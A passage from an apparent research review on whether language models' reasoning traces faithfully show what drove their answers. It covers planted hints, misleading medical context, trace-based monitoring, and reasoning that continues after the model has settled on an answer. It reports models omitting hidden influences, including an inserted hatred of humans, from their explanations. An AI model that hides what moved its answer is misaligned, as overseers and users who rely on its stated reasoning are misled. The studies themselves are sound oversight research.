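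The researchers also asked the models why the item was missing. When the inserted reason was a hatred of humans, the models' explanations mentioned it in only 1.0–17.9% of cases and were otherwise unrelated to it. With milder reasons, the range was 14.2–70.9%. Asking a model afterwards what it relied on, as some evidence-use scores do, is therefore a poor substitute for changing the input.

### When the trace omits what moved the answer

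A trace can affect the answer and still leave out an important influence on it. In *Correct but Incomplete*, Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie added the correct answer to prompts, presented as the user's guess. They tested six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on school science, arithmetic and factual questions, and accuracy rose by about 3 to 58 percentage points.

They then read 180 traces, 30 per model, from cases where a wrong answer had become correct. Depending on the model, 90–100% of the traces did not credit the guess. Of those, 37–59% still contained a valid argument for the answer. A checker that tests whether each step follows could pass these traces, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that the guess had influenced the answer.

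The researchers did not add an irrelevant or incorrect guess as a control, so some of the answers may have changed for other reasons. This is most likely where the guess barely helped, as with Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic. Richards and colleagues claim only that such traces exist, not that they are common in normal use.

A user's guess also differs from a retrieved passage, which gives the model facts to reason about. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared the two influences by adding a misleading sentence to 8,627 medical questions. One version of the sentence made a false clinical claim supporting a wrong option, much as a bad passage might. The other only asserted that the wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose that option 21% of the time after the false claim and 49% after the bare assertion.

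On a subset of 1,153 questions, the models' traces omitted the added sentence in 2–19% of cases, while the responses that users see omitted it in 10–93%. GPT-5.4's responses left out 52% of the false claims and 87% of the assertions. OpenAI does not release the model's full traces.

These traces look much more open than those in the first study, partly because the standard was easier to meet. For the false claims, Linzmayer and Elhadad counted any restatement as a mention, while Richards and colleagues required the trace to credit the guess or check its reasoning against it. Linzmayer and Elhadad also counted cases where the added sentence had not changed the answer. Concept coverage needs only a restatement, so the medical results are probably a better guide to how often concept coverage would miss an influential passage. The medical results also show that traces are useful for oversight.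 A language model that read the traces and had guidance on what to look for caught 78% of the corrupted decisions with a 5% false alarm rate, compared with at most 32% when it read only responses.

### Influence without mention

Critics often call a trace unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such a trace may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. No short text can describe everything a model does internally, and what the trace includes may still have helped the model reach its answer.

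They test this by separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let *x* be the question and *c* the trace the model writes for it. Adding a hint gives the question *x*ₕ and a new trace *c*ₕ. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then:

- Direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)
- Indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

The direct effect of a hint is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the hint is added but the old trace is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the old trace is replaced with the one the model wrote after seeing the hint, but the hint itself is left out. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with neither the hint nor the new trace, 0.40 with only the hint, and 0.35 with only the new trace. The direct effect is 0.30 and the indirect effect is 0.25, so the trace carries some of the hint's influence even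 if the model never mentions the hint in it.

Zaman and Srivastava applied this to traces that did not mention the hint. When the hint was a suggestion attributed to a Stanford professor, the indirect effect was significant for all three small models and all three datasets they tested, and it was often about as large as the direct effect.

Their other argument is weaker. They generated many traces for each question and found that the chance of at least one mentioning the professor rose with the number of attempts, to nearly 90% for one model after 16. But if a model mentions a hint only 10% of the time, 16 independent attempts will produce at least one mention 81% of the time. A clinician reads only one trace, so it doesn't help her that another might have been more complete. When the hint was in metadata or a pattern of black squares, extra attempts made little difference for the small models.

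Linzmayer and Elhadad also found that an added sentence can influence the answer without being mentioned in the trace. They took 40 traces in which a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had reached the planted answer without mentioning the added sentence. They cut each trace at several points, attached the first part to the original question and had the model answer 30 times. The planted answer typically reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the trace when the added sentence was a false clinical claim, and nearly three-quarters of the way through when it was a bare assertion. They did not run the same test on unaffected traces, so part of the later rise may reflect how models normally approach an answer.

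A passage can therefore shape a trace that repeats none of its concepts. A reader could not detect this by comparing the two texts.

### When the model settles on its answer

A model may also settle on its answer long before the trace ends. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, estimated when this happens from the model's internal activations after each step. They counted the model as committed once the probability of the correct answer, as estimated from those activations, rose above 0.3, and checked whether the trace had stated that answer yet.

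Suppose a trace has six steps, the model passes the threshold at step 2, and the trace first states the answer at step 5. The internal measure and the text agree at step 1, when neither shows the answer, and at steps 5 and 6, when both do, so alignment is 3/6, or 50%.

Across nine models and seven reasoning benchmarks, average alignment was 61.9%. In 58.0% of the mismatches detected, the trace continued while the internal measure barely changed. Replacing the text of these steps had almost no effect on accuracy, while replacing neighboring or random steps lowered accuracy more. This suggests that much of the text did not contribute to the answer.

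The 61.9% averages very different results, and differences in timing don't easily explain some of the variation. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, alignment was 89.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, 19.3% for the 14B version and 89.7% for the 32B version. The measure may be sensitive to how each model formats its answers. It also tracks only the correct answer, so it can't show when a model settled on a wrong one.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence that late steps are often unnecessary. They measured the answer's probability after each step and found that it often stabilized suddenly, well before the reasoning ended. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

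Neither result means that the whole trace has no effect on the answer. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared eight models' answers before and after reasoning. Models trained to imitate the traces of a stronger reasoning model changed their answers in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. Reasoning was already known to help little on most of the tasks, so these rates may not apply to questions that require combining several passages. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the trace was only a justification, since the model may have considered alternatives before returning to its first choice.

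They also planted hints and tracked the probability of the hinted answer through each trace. In some of the imitating models, traces that never acknowledged the hint still raised the probability of the hinted answer. In QwQ-32B, one of the models trained by reinforcement learning, that probability was high from the start even when the trace cited the hint as a reason. Evidence that a trace guided an answer therefore doesn't establish that it gives the reason for the answer, or vice versa.

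### Interpreting the evidence gap

The evidence gap is the share of concepts in the entailing passages that the trace leaves out. A small gap does not prove that the answer relied on those passages. Suppose a model answers from memory, in its first step, that corroded cables closed the Harlow bridge. Its later steps go through passages 1 and 2 and mention the loss of strength, the county, the detour, the engineers and the repair bill. The gap is close to 0, but the model would have given the same answer without the passages.

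A large gap does not prove that the model ignored the evidence it retrieved, either. A model could take the cause from passage 1, write only "Corroded cables are the likeliest cause", and still have a gap of 0.75.

Counting only the concepts that appear before the answer stops changing would help with the first problem. Researchers could find that point by cutting the trace after each step and asking the model for an answer. This would exclude the discussion of passages 1 and 2, but some early concepts might still have no effect on the answer.

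A more direct approach combines an edit to the passages with a test of the trace. Researchers change corrosion to flood damage in the passages and have the model write a new trace and answer. If the answer changes, they restore the original passages, keep the new trace and ask for the answer again.

| Test | Answer | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Edited passages, new trace | Corrosion | The model remembered the cause or rejected the edit |
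| Edited passages, new trace | Flood damage | The answer relied on the passages |
| Original passages, trace from the edited ones | Flood damage | The trace carried the passages' influence |
| Original passages, trace from the edited ones | Corrosion | The passages or memory outweighed the trace |

The last result would not show that the trace was useless, because the model might still have relied on it when nothing contradicted it. Researchers should keep the trace and passages in the same positions as in the system they are studying, or they may measure the effect of prompt order instead.
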